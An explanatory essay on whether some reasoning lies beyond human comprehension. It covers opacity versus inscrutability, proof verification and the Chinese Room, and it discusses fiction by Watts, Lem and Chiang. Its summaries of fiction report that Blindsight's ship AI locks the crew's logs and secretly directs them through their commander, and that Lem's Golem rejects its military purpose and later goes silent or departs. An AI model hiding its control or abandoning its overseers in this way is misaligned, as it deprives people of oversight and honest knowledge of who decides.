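# Reasoning Beyond Human Comprehension: Can Non-Human Minds Think in Ways People Cannot Follow?

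## What does it mean to say that reasoning is beyond human comprehension?

Reasoning is beyond human comprehension if no human could follow the step-by-step inferences that lead to its conclusion. The reasoner might be an alien, an enhanced person or a machine. Whether any such reasoning exists is an open question in philosophy. The idea is also a recurring theme in science fiction, including Peter Watts' novel *Blindsight* (2006), which uses "baseline" for a person without technological or genetic enhancement.

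A recent hard case comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Torres reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no version for people to read. Whether the proof is beyond human comprehension depends on what it means to comprehend a proof and on who is trying to understand it.

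### Four things a person can do with an argument

A person can check one step of an argument, take in all of it, understand why the conclusion is true, or know that it is true. These usually go together, so they are easy to confuse.

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, a treatise he left unfinished in the 1620s, René Descartes distinguished checking a single step from surveying a whole argument. A person sees a single inference directly, which Descartes called intuition, but follows a long deduction link by link, relying on memory for the earlier links. Suppose somebody works out how a magnitude A relates to B, then B to C, C to D and D to E. That person does not yet see how A relates to E, and cannot work it out without remembering all four relations. Descartes recommended going through the series repeatedly until one hardly needs to rely on memory. He also warned that even the smallest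 oversight "breaks the chain" and makes the conclusion uncertain.

Different people can do the checking and the surveying. Eric Schliesser's essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the human computers who produced giant mathematical tables under Gaspard de Prony during the French Revolution. Each worker needed to understand only their own step, while the master mathematician could, at least in principle, survey the whole.

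Seeing why a conclusion holds is something else again, and an example from Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, brings it out well. Take the keys 1 to 9 on a calculator. Pick any row, column or main diagonal, type its three digits, then type them again in reverse: 123321, say, or 741147. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides every one of them. Sixteen divisions prove it, and leave it looking like a coincidence. Now notice that the three digits always go up or down by equal amounts, so they have the form a, a+d, a+2d. Writing out the six-digit number and collecting terms gives

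111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Both proofs are correct and anyone with school algebra can survey either. Only the algebra shows why the result holds.

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people are not content to find each step of a proof correct; they also want to know why the steps come in this order and no other. There are ways to test whether someone has this further understanding. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Some are modest, such as explaining the matter in one's own words. Others are more demanding, such as drawing the right conclusion when the premises change a little, or finding the right explanation when the conclusion changes a little. Someone who has grasped the algebra above can say at once that 37 also divides 135531,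 although 1, 3 and 5 do not lie in a line on the keypad. Someone who has only done the sixteen divisions would have to do another to find out.

Beisbart uses a thought experiment to show that checking every step of a computation is not the same as understanding it. Susan, a super-scientist, has checked every computation in a huge computer simulation and knows every intermediate value. She may still not grasp that a variable rose above 1 at some step because of the values that three variables had one step earlier. She also may not be able to work out what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

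Knowing that a conclusion is true requires the least of a person, who can rely on a calculator, a trustworthy colleague or a proof checker. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, treats verifying a proof, communicating it and having other mathematicians digest it as separate goals, and he calls the prospect of a correct proof that nobody understands "no longer hypothetical". But the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand, and that give them insight. This dispute is partly about a word, and we can avoid it by using two verbs. To *follow* an argument is to grasp each step, hold the whole structure in mind and see why the steps lead to the conclusion. To *verify* it is to establish that it is correct, by whatever means.

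### Hidden steps and steps in plain view

Reasoning is *opaque* to a person who does not know the relevant steps or cannot inspect them. For example, if a bank keeps its formula for scoring loan applicants secret, an applicant cannot follow the bank's reasoning, even though the formula might be simple enough for a child to apply. Reasoning is *inscrutable* to a person who can inspect every step and still cannot follow it. The distinction matters because disclosing the steps removes only opacity.

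The literature does not always do so. Much of it starts from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, sets out the two definitions that Humphreys gave in 2009:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t just in case there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t.
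- A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

As San Pedro points out, plain opacity depends on what X happens to know, so it can disappear as X learns more. Essential opacity depends only on X's capacities. Humphreys left the term "epistemically relevant element" rather vague. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) takes an element to be something like a step or a change of state, and counts it as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. On this reading, different people need different elements. For example, an engineer may want the numerical settings inside a program, which would not help a loan applicant.

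Beisbart objects that, under this definition, whether a simulation is opaque depends on how we divide it, and he seems right. If we divide a climate simulation into large pieces, such as the state of the model at each date, a scientist may well know all of them, and the simulation is then not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This fits ordinary speech better, but it covers both steps that people cannot see and steps that they can see but cannot follow, so it loses the distinction between opaque and inscrutable.

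Selbst and Barocas (2018) draw that distinction and add another in their law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They discuss machine learning, in which a program extracts rules from many examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. They argue that the resulting models are distinctive because they can be inscrutable and can be non-intuitive. People also complain that the models are secret or that only specialists can read them, but Selbst and Barocas reply that both complaints apply equally to many decisions made without machine learning.

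A model is inscrutable, on their account, if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that an expert would struggle to understand them even after seeing them all. As a minimum test, they ask whether a person can work out the right outputs from the inputs by running the model in their head. This gets harder as the number of variables grows, or if the output rises and falls haphazardly as an input steadily increases, or jumps for no apparent reason.

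A non-intuitive model may be simple. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to a person based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast. Such a rule is easy to survey and apply, but nobody could give a sensible explanation of why it works. An inscrutable model, by contrast, is one that people cannot survey.

Reasoning can also be hard to comprehend because a program constructs its own features, patterns it uses to sort its inputs, that have no equivalent in human thought. Selbst and Barocas put this problem in a footnote because it mattered little for credit scoring. Humphreys later used the term "representational opacity" in this connection. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that such features may stand for quantities with no clear meaning for scientists in the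 field. People lack the concept they need to understand such a feature, and they would still lack it if the program were disclosed and they studied it patiently.

### Incomprehensible to whom?

All of these definitions depend on who is trying to understand. A person who cannot follow a calculation unaided may find it routine with a pencil, a computer and ten years of training, and the scientific community may understand things that she cannot. But that understanding can be divided among its members. Beisbart cites the philosopher Cyrille Imbert's observation that when experts from several fields run a simulation together, expertise in one field is not enough to understand all of it. It is then possible that nobody understands the whole simulation, even though somebody understands each part. Whether to call that comprehension is a choice, and people often make claims about what "we" can understand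 without saying which choice they have made.

Whether people can follow a process also depends on how much time they have. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) calls a process opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time to decide. The same document may therefore be opaque to an official who has an afternoon to read it but not to a research group that has a decade.

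The claim that humans "cannot" follow some reasoning can also be stronger or weaker. Humphreys wrote that no human or group of humans can *in practice* reproduce or understand the computations in simulations. Zednik accordingly reads Humphreys' "impossible" as a practical limit that depends on time, money and computing power, and that better tools would reduce. San Pedro reads essential opacity as the minimum opacity that an agent's nature allows. The two readings are closer than they look, because lifespan and reading speed are also part of human nature.

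Descartes saw that some enumerations have more items than anybody could live long enough to go through, but that many of them can be handled by sorting the items into a few classes and examining the classes. The algebra about the calculator does this by replacing sixteen cases with one formula. So an argument that is too long for people to follow when written one way may be short enough when written another. Reasoning is incomprehensible in principle only if people could not follow any rewriting of it, even with unlimited time, training and equipment. Philosophers who believe in cognitive closure, the supposed inability of a kind of mind to form certain concepts at all, are making a claim this strong.

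### A long multiplication and a one-line proof

Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the method taught in school means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, then adding up the million small products. At five seconds a product and eight hours a day, the products alone would take a person nearly six months. A careful worker who makes one mistake in every ten thousand products would get about a hundred of them wrong. She can check any step and knows why the method works, but she cannot keep the whole calculation in mind or trust her final answer. More people would help, and a computer would give the answer in a moment, but more lessons in arithmetic would make no difference.

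In 1990 the mathematician Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 9 + 4. Gupta and Pruthi write out the argument, which depends on the concept of an *involution*. A reader who doesn't know the concept cannot check even one step. Neither six months of rereading nor a calculator will help her, because she lacks the definition. An involution is a rule that pairs off the members of a collection, so that applying it twice brings every member back to itself. A member may be its own partner, and if the collection has an odd number of members, at least one must be.

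For the prime 13, the collection consists of the triples of positive whole numbers x, y, z for which x² + 4yz = 13. These are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier's proof uses a cleverly chosen involution to show that the number of triples is odd for every prime of this kind. A much simpler involution swaps y and z. Because the number of triples is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, and in that triple y equals z. For 13, that triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1² = 3² + 2², a sum of two squares.

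So people can do the multiplication with enough time and helpers, and teaching them a new concept lets them check the steps of the one-line proof. But the concept alone may not let them see why the proof takes those steps. Gupta and Pruthi note that many mathematicians verify Zagier's proof easily and still struggle to understand it, because nothing in it shows why anyone would think of those triples or of that first involution.

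### Questions that evidence can settle

The general claim that some reasoning is beyond human comprehension is too vague to test, but more specific versions can be tested. One question is whether there is any valid step that a trained adult could not check after someone explained the rule behind it. Experiments can measure how many relations people hold in mind at once, how fast errors build up as an argument gets longer, and how much paper and computers help. Researchers can also test whether people can come to understand why a stronger reasoner's conclusion holds by teaching them its solution and then giving them a variation to solve, as Hills' list suggests. If people accept conclusions they have not followed, researchers can count how often those conclusions turn out to be false.

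Claims that people could never follow a piece of reasoning, even in principle, are harder to test. One person who learns to follow the reasoning refutes the claim, but even if a thousand people fail, they might have succeeded with a better teacher, a better notation or another ten years. Experiments can therefore show where people stop under given conditions, but showing that no conditions would ever suffice also requires a theoretical argument.

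## How does Blindsight portray minds that people cannot follow?

*Blindsight* begins in 2082, when 65,536 objects form a grid around the Earth, apparently photograph the whole planet, and burn up together. The authorities trace a radio signal to the outer solar system and send a ship, *Theseus*, to investigate. The crew finds an enormous structure that calls itself Rorschach, growing in orbit around a dark body ten times as heavy as Jupiter. The crew includes a biologist, a soldier, a linguist who shares her brain with several other personalities, and the narrator, Siri Keeton, who has to explain the others to people at home. All of them have implants or other alterations, so the characters who fail to understand things in this novel already have abilities well beyond those of ordinary humans.

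### The ship's AI and the vampire

The crew call the ship's AI the Captain. It takes them half a light year from home while they hibernate, and they wake to find the communications logs locked. It speaks only to their commander, Jukka Sarasti, through a cable into his brainstem. Nobody has shown the crew the Captain's reasoning, so they cannot tell whether they could follow it. Near the end Keeton learns that the Captain has been giving its orders through Sarasti, because people dislike taking orders from machines. The reasoning the crew had failed to follow, which they took to be Sarasti's, was the Captain's.

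Sarasti is a vampire. In the novel, vampires were a human subspecies that preyed on other humans and died out. Geneticists have brought them back because they are superb at finding patterns. In *Notes and References*, an appendix on his website, Watts gives a mock-scientific explanation for this skill: the regions of a vampire's brain have few connections with one another, so each had to become very good at working alone.

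Keeton's friend Robert Paglino illustrates the difference between vampires and people with a Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire box in which either of two square faces can seem to be in front. People see the cube one way and then the other, while vampires see it both ways at once. Paglino says that vampires simply see things that people have to work out step by step. He adds that no unaugmented human could name every prime number below a billion off the top of their head.

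The primes are a poor example of reasoning that people cannot follow, because although the list of 50,847,534 is too long to recite, anyone can check an entry with at most 3,401 divisions. The cube is a better example, because a person cannot see both readings at once, however much time or paper they have. But they can still describe each reading, work out what follows from it, and compare the results. Sarasti may find a conclusion by seeing both readings at once, but the conclusion can be justified without doing so.

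In one briefing, for example, it takes Sarasti, a vampire, to pick out the key picture, but the crew can follow the argument from it. He first presents masses of orbital data and five-dimensional plots, and Keeton can barely make out the conclusion. Then he shows the crew a single picture, in which part of a glowing trail in the atmosphere is slightly out of place. The probe that took it had approached from an unusually wide angle, and no other probe recorded anything odd. Within a minute, the crew work out that something huge is hiding there and that its camouflage works only along the line between it and their ship.

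The crew often don't try to follow Sarasti's reasoning. The soldier, Amanda Bates, says it makes little sense to question his orders when the crew are all "about a hundred IQ points short of understanding the answer". When he announces that they have fifteen days left, nobody asks where the number came from. In an earlier conversation with Bates, Keeton cites Sarasti's most impressive prediction, which located some aliens inside a vast maze almost to the metre. Bates counters that Rorschach was growing more of these creatures all the time, so the team would have met some wherever it landed. If she is right, Sarasti's reputation for incomprehensible reasoning made an ordinary inference look superhuman and discouraged anyone from checking it.

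### Rorschach and the scramblers

Rorschach speaks fluent English, learned from years of radio traffic between human ships. Kirkus Reviews says it "talks eagerly but says nothing of consequence". For hours it warns the crew to keep away and never gives a clear reason. The linguist Susan James and her other personalities begin to suspect that it does not understand the conversation, and they test it with remarks that have several meanings. In one, they say that their cousins "lie about the family tree", which could mean that the cousins tell untruths about it or lounge around it. Rorschach asks to hear more about the tree without asking which meaning they intend. After trying an invented word and an obscene insult, they conclude that it is putting replies together by rule, without understanding them.

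This is a weak test, because people often let ambiguous remarks pass, and a good enough set of rules would include one for asking what the speaker meant. When the ship sends a probe closer, Rorschach tells the crew that they are wrong to think nobody is there, and threatens to kill James first. Rules copied from human quarrels could also produce a threat, so the crew still do not know whether Rorschach has a mind. They cannot agree on what it wants either. The biologist, Isaac Szpindel, thinks "hostile" may apply only to life on Earth. Bates points out that Rorschach might be defending itself.

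Rorschach also feeds itself by steering a stream of rocks along chaotic paths. Bates says this would require knowing the starting values of a million variables to ten decimal places, which even vampires cannot do. This is still a calculation from familiar laws of motion, though a very large one.

The creatures inside Rorschach are harder to dismiss. The crew call them scramblers. They look like huge bony starfish and have no brains. The crew capture two, and James keeps them in separate cells. She shows one of them a shape, then hurts both with microwaves until the other picks the same shape from a menu. Whenever they succeed, she knows what information must have passed between them. In six and a half minutes they go from yellow squares to telling apart two shifting twenty-six-faced solids that differ by one face in a single frame. Ten minutes after she shows them that one plus one is two,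 they supply ten-digit primes on demand.

The linguist Susan James can talk to the alien scramblers in a simple language of icons. She also knows what they are telling each other, and she has recorded every movement and every change in the patterns on their skin. She still cannot find the code they use, or even follow how they count. This is the closest the novel comes to inscrutable reasoning, because the evidence is in plain view and an expert with excellent tools cannot interpret it. But she has had only hours, with two dying subjects, and human scripts have resisted scholars for centuries before somebody read them.

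In that language, James asks a scrambler to name the objects on a screen. It lists a polyhedron, a star and Rorschach, but leaves out the scrambler shown with them. After a painful jolt of microwaves, it answers correctly. The exchange makes James wonder whether scramblers know things without knowing that they know them.

### Keeton's trade

Keeton is a "synthesist". When he was a child, surgeons removed half his brain to cure his epilepsy, and he learned to get along with people by watching how they behaved and working out rules. He now does this for a living. By the 2080s, machines and enhanced people produce answers that their clients can neither understand nor check. The clients can take these answers on faith or hire a synthesist to simplify them. Network Ecologies' *On Peter Watts' Blindsight* calls Keeton an "anti-specialist" among specialists.

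His girlfriend Chelsea asks how he can translate something he does not understand. He replies that patterns carry their own intelligence, and that if he transforms a pattern correctly, the content comes along with it. This is true of some transformations. A pupil can rearrange an equation by the rules of algebra and keep it true without knowing what the letters stand for, and a proof checker can apply the rules of logic in the same way. But these methods work because mathematicians have shown that the rules never lead from a truth to a falsehood, and Keeton has no such guarantee. When he simplifies, he leaves things out, and somebody has to know what matters to decide what can safely be omitted.

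Keeton repeatedly fails to understand or respond to others. He cannot read Robert Cunningham, the biologist who replaces Szpindel, because Cunningham senses and acts through laboratory machines and Keeton has been watching only his body. He misses the scramblers' conversation, although anyone could find it in the ship's records. When Chelsea is dying and calls him, he searches thousands of other people's farewells for a rule for what to say, and never answers. He even comes to suspect that he could read Szpindel only because Szpindel liked him and let him. Early on, he admits that his profession may be a confidence trick that lets people avoid admitting they cannot understand their own creations.

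In Watts's *Blindsight*, Sarasti eventually attacks Keeton, cuts his hand in two, and orders him to stop transposing and understand something for once. Sarasti then delivers the novel's main argument, that intelligence does not need consciousness. But Keeton introduces the speech by admitting that he can report only what he heard, which may not be what Sarasti said. Readers therefore cannot check whether Keeton has interpreted even this argument correctly.

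### Blindsight and the Chinese Room

The novel takes its name from a neurological condition. In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues examined a man known as D.B., who was blind in much of the left half of his visual field because surgeons had removed part of the visual cortex on the right side of his brain. He said he saw nothing in the blind area, but when the researchers flashed a light there and asked him to guess where it was, he pointed to it fairly accurately. He could also usually tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one. He was surprised to hear how well he had done.

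James suggests that scramblers have something like blindsight in every sense. The real condition supports her idea only modestly. People with blindsight generally see much less well than sighted people, and many use what they detect only when made to guess. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they may have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. So blindsight is evidence that a brain can sort some visual information without clear awareness, but it falls far short of showing that a brain could design a starship without any awareness.

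Watts' other model is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he matches the symbols by their shapes, and he passes out the symbols the book prescribes. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not by itself enough for understanding, since the man has everything a computer running the program would have.

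The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rule book and paper does. Keeton, who describes himself as a Chinese Room, gives this reply to Chelsea and says that nobody would expect a single neuron to understand English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say this begs the question, because the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man running it does not.

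Classics of Science Fiction's *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2026) describes the Chinese Room as an argument against the idea that a computer able to do everything a human can would also be conscious, but Searle's original argument was about understanding. James infers that Rorschach does not understand what it says, and Watts also asks whether a creature needs to be conscious to be intelligent. The difference between understanding and consciousness matters because one could accept the systems reply, and so grant that scramblers understand a great deal, while denying that they are conscious.

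Searle wanted to show that excellent performance does not prove understanding. Watts asks what purpose understanding serves if performance can be excellent without it. Sarasti tells Keeton that the brain begins a movement before a person consciously decides to make it, that pianists play worse when they think about their fingers, and that scientific ideas often arrive after people stop working on the problem. He also says that consciousness is slow and distracting. While Keeton attends to the pain in his hand, he misses the next threat.

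These examples show that people do many things well without attending to how they do them, but not that anyone could have learned to do them that way. Sarasti anticipates this objection and answers that machines already learn without being conscious. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all learning requires consciousness, but it doesn't show that consciousness is useless to animals like us, who may have no other way to learn.

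In his notes, Watts also cites a 2006 study by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues. Volunteers read descriptions of several cars, then spent a few minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. When the descriptions included many facts, those who had solved anagrams chose the best car more often, which the researchers attributed to unconscious thought. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no such advantage.

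Watts claims less than the vampire in his novel does. He calls the book "a thought experiment" and says that people are probably right to expect natural selection to have weeded out consciousness if it were useless. *Best SFF Novels of the Decade* (2011) ranks *Blindsight* as the best hard science fiction novel of its decade, and also says that its author is not convinced of everything the central argument implies.

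### Would an unconscious mind be harder to follow?

Even if Watts is right that an intelligent creature need not be conscious, people might still be able to understand its reasoning. A pocket calculator is presumably not conscious, and an engineer can explain everything it does. The man in the Chinese Room can follow each rule in his book. Conversely, a mathematician may be fully conscious of a proof that nobody else can follow, and Sarasti would be just as hard to follow if he were fully conscious.

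Consciousness does affect what a reasoner can report. A person who has reasoned consciously can often describe the steps, whereas D.B. could not say how he knew where the light was. An unconscious reasoner might have no such report to give, which would make its reasoning opaque. But researchers can look for the hidden steps by other means, as they do when they trace the routes that visual signals take through the brain. Conscious reports are also not always reliable. Watts' notes mention experiments in which electrical stimulation of the brain made people move, and they insisted that they had chosen to.

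Consciousness may matter more for understanding goals. People often work out what somebody wants by imagining themselves in the same position, and Keeton repeatedly asks the reader to imagine being a machine or a synthesist. A scrambler may have no experience to imagine. Scramblers may also misunderstand people. Late in the novel, Keeton works out how human speech might look to an intelligence with no sense of self. Much of it would be talk about feelings and selves, which would take effort to decode and contain nothing useful. Such an intelligence might reasonably conclude that the signal was meant to waste its resources and that whoever sent it was attacking.

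Readers of this passage can easily follow the aliens' reasoning once they have one unfamiliar premise. They also need only one premise to understand how a scrambler makes itself invisible. The brain takes in little of what a person sees while their eyes are jumping from one point to another, so the scrambler moves only then. Inventing that trick on the spot is far beyond human ability, but Cunningham explains it to Keeton in a few sentences.

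### *Echopraxia*

Watts returned to this world in *Echopraxia* (2014). Its main character, Daniel Brüks, is a field biologist and a baseline human who ends up among the Bicameral Order, monks who have altered their brains and joined them into a group mind. They speak in tongues and reach scientific discoveries through something like religious rapture. Their discoveries work, but they cannot give outsiders a derivation that an ordinary scientist could follow. Brüks has to rely on an interpreter, Lianna Lutterodt, much as Keeton's clients relied on him.

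The monks show more clearly than anyone in *Blindsight* that people can trust conclusions without following the reasoning behind them. If the monks' predictions keep coming true, outsiders have a reason to believe the next one, even though they cannot understand how the monks reached it. This is weaker than checking a proof. From a good record, Brüks can infer little about a very different kind of prediction, and nothing about whether the monks are telling him everything.

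Some critics complained that Watts tells readers about the monks' powers in *Echopraxia* and never shows them. This is a little unfair, since the monks defend their monastery by steering an artificial tornado at their attackers, but the complaint has more force when applied to how they think. *Blindsight* gives the reader puzzles, such as the misplaced trail and the invisible scrambler, and then the solutions, so the reader can judge that the solutions are clever. In *Echopraxia*, the reader more often learns that the monks foresaw something and has to take their brilliance on trust. That puts the reader in Brüks's position, but it also makes a superhuman plan hard to distinguish from a convenient plot.

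Watts had faced a milder version of this problem before. After *Blindsight* came out, readers wrote that they loved it without understanding all the terminology, and in *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons*, Watts (2006) compared them to landlubbers enjoying a sea story. Those readers could look up the terms with help from the 144 numbered references in his notes, but no reader can look up how the Bicamerals arrived at their discoveries, because Watts would have had to work that out himself.

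## How have other writers depicted minds greater than their own?

Early in his career, the American science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The influential magazine editor John W. Campbell turned it down. The Lifeboat Foundation, drawing on Vinge's account, gives Campbell's reply as "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge did write about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind in "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). According to the blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012), his younger sister had persuaded him to replace the human with a chimpanzee.

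Vinge came to think that Campbell had noticed a general problem. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, he says that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that writers who imagine intelligences greater than ours face a similar limit. He later described, in *Technological Singularity*, colleagues who felt "an opaque wall across the future" and had tricks for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. Vinge used one himself in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which the laws of nature rule out superhuman minds in our part of the galaxy.

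The LessWrong page also gives AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's blunter version of the point, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can cheat a little by spending a month on a reply that a character makes in a second, or by choosing the answer before making up the question. This makes a character look quick and far-sighted, but it doesn't give the character ideas that the author could not have had.

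Still, Campbell's objection is about inventing a line of thought, which is usually much harder than following one. Many people can check Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares, but few could have invented it. So Campbell could have been right that nobody could write Vinge's story, even if ordinary readers, shown the amplified man's thoughts, could have followed every one. Reasoning that no human can follow is a harder problem for a writer. Even an author who had a transcript of it could not tell whether it was a good one, and readers would see gibberish.

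### Telling it from the inside

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) comes close to the story that Campbell thought impossible. Leon Greco, a designer, nearly drowns in icy water, and doctors repair his brain with a drug called hormone K. His scores on intelligence tests rise sharply. A fourth injection causes violent convulsions and makes him far more intelligent still. He evades the government agents hunting him, learns to control his bodily functions, and sees large patterns, which he calls gestalts, everywhere. According to Rec League's *Understand*, he also invents a language to help himself think.

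Leon tells all this in the first person and in ordinary English, so he can report having a thought without saying what it is. In the same way, a diarist could truthfully write "today I saw how the whole of physics fits together" without explaining any physics. Leon even has to use English to tell us that he finds it too weak for his ideas. The reader learns what he concludes, how beautiful he finds it and what he does next, but most of the steps in between are missing.

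Leon's goals, on the other hand, are easy to understand. He wants to go on perceiving patterns for their own sake, while Reynolds, another patient who has had the drug, wants to use his abilities for other people's benefit. SuperSummary, a study guide, draws the same contrast and describes Leon as arrogant and selfish. The reason they fight is also easy to understand, since each is in the way of what the other wants. Reynolds wins by speaking a single word, which destroys Leon because Leon understands how it works. Chiang doesn't explain the mechanism in enough detail for a reader to judge whether such a word could exist.

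### A machine that lectures down

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem found a neater solution by having the superhuman mind simplify its own thoughts. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, he presents "Golem XIV" as a scholarly edition of a computer's lectures, with a foreword, instructions for visitors and an afterword dated 2047. The Pentagon builds Golem to plan wars, but Golem announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it talks to scientists. The programme has cost $276 billion and, in one professor's view, has produced some philosophers.

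Irving Creve, the fictional scientist who writes the foreword, warns that the book contains only a small part of what Golem has said. Much of the rest would be incomprehensible to anyone alive or require specialist training. At first, Golem's remarks would suddenly become too difficult for everyone in the room, which the staff called its "escape". It has since learned to be careful, like a trained elephant playing with people. Gauges above the moderator's seat show how much of the machine is taking part in the conversation, usually between a tenth and a hundredth.

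Golem begins its first lecture by explaining that it will use images and parables because its listeners need them. It has never held a stone or breathed air, so it started with abstraction and had to work to learn pictures. It then argues that intelligence was a makeshift to fill the gap left when evolution took away the inherited instructions that tell an animal what to do, and that people are wrong to see it as a gift added to what other animals have. Anyone can follow this argument, and can also dispute it, since many animals learn a great deal and keep their instincts.

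So the audience can follow every step of a simplified argument, but they don't get Golem's own reasons and can't find out whether the parables leave out something essential. Keeton's clients in *Blindsight* had the same trouble with his summaries. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem says he shares many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man, though Golem expresses them with more emphasis and pathos, and he rejects its view that human emotions are redundant. The actual reader therefore gets a lecture that a very clever man could write, and Lem uses the frame to tell us that something greater lies behind it.

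Golem has its own limits. MIT houses a second machine, Honest Annie, which stopped answering people after nine months of education. Golem tries several times to communicate with Annie, is disappointed, and regards her as an unsolved problem. Some of the scientists conclude that humans, Golem and Annie stand on three successive levels of intellect, though Creve is undecided.

One night, soon after Golem's last lecture, both machines draw extra power for a few minutes, and from then on Golem is silent too. The narrator of the afterword believes that they left on purpose, but he does not know whether they went on some invisible journey or met with disaster on the way. Lem leaves out the machines' goal as well as their reasoning. Silence is also easy to write, and a broken machine would also be silent. Lem allows for a breakdown, since some of the commentators in his book decide that Golem was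 already in decay when it gave the last lecture, which they find badly organised. Nothing the scientists recover from the machine settles whether it left or broke down.

### A message with nobody to ask

Lem had already written about a mind that explains nothing. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), American scientists in the Nevada desert study a stream of neutrinos from space that seems to carry a message. From one small fragment they make "Frog Eggs", a jelly that sustains itself by nuclear reactions but proves useless as a weapon. Kirkus Reviews describes the message as addressed to civilisations developed far beyond ours, and its real meaning stays unknown. New scientists arrive with new theories, and EBSCO points out that the number of theories strengthens the suspicion that nobody will ever know much for certain. The narrator, the mathematician Peter Hogarth, still believes that the message's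 Senders meant well, but without great confidence.

The scientists have a fragment of the message and a product they made from it, Frog Eggs. They do not have the whole message, and they do not know why it takes the form it does or what the Senders' purpose was. They cannot even be sure that the Senders intended Frog Eggs, which may be only a by-product. Lerner, one of the scientists, argues that the signal is a natural phenomenon, which would mean there is no reasoning behind it to follow. SFRA Review's *Review of His Master's Voice and Return from the Stars* (2021) finds his case reasonable.

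But even if Lerner is wrong, the novel doesn't show that the Senders' thoughts are too difficult for people. Even a message as simple as a shopping list is unreadable in a good cipher to anyone without the key. SFRA Review attributes the failure to the enormous gap in time, and to words, concepts and contexts that would differ too widely between the two civilisations. The scientists have never been given this background. In the terms used earlier, the message is opaque to them, but nobody can tell whether it is also inscrutable without the missing context.

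### Human science after the superhumans

Human interpreters have more success in Chiang's "Catching crumbs from the table", which appeared in *Nature* in June 2000. He renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The story is an editorial in a scientific journal that has not received any original research for twenty-five years (Chiang, 2000). "Metahumans", whose brains were altered before birth, now do the research and share it by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. The journals print translations into human language, but these puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

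Human scientists have therefore turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of others' work. Some decipher the translated papers, and experiments recently confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old publications on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them. The boldest observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. They use a portable metahuman detector, which no human understands, to measure neutrinos from a giant collider under the Gobi Desert, and they are arguing about the readings.

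These scientists often don't know why something works. They can use the detector and check a proposed reading against nature without knowing why anyone would have thought of it. The 4 gravitons blog post *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls the picture "oddly familiar". Mathematicians face a similar job when a machine gives them a proof in Lean. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, read Chiang's fiction as postcolonial, and this story suits that reading. The editorial mentions critics who compare hermeneutics to Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel is already on sale. It replies that humans and metahumans are not competing, so the work can be worth doing for its own sake.

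The editorial also has a stronger argument. Metahumans may overlook discoveries that matter only to ordinary people, such as a therapy that would let adults upgrade their minds gradually. This could be true however clever metahumans are, because it depends on what they care about. The closing consolation is weaker. The editorial says that the humans who invented the technologies that made metahumans possible "were no smarter than we". But people can make things they don't understand, and the editorial has already described parents who watch a metahuman child grow incomprehensible to them.

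Chiang's hope and Lem's pessimism reflect different assumptions about how much evidence a superior mind leaves behind, more than different views of how far it can surpass a human one. Chiang's scientists have terabytes of text, rough translations, and working devices, and they share a planet and most of their biology with the authors. They can often test their guesses about meaning. Lem's scientists have one signal and nobody to ask, and their only success fits too many theories to show which is right.

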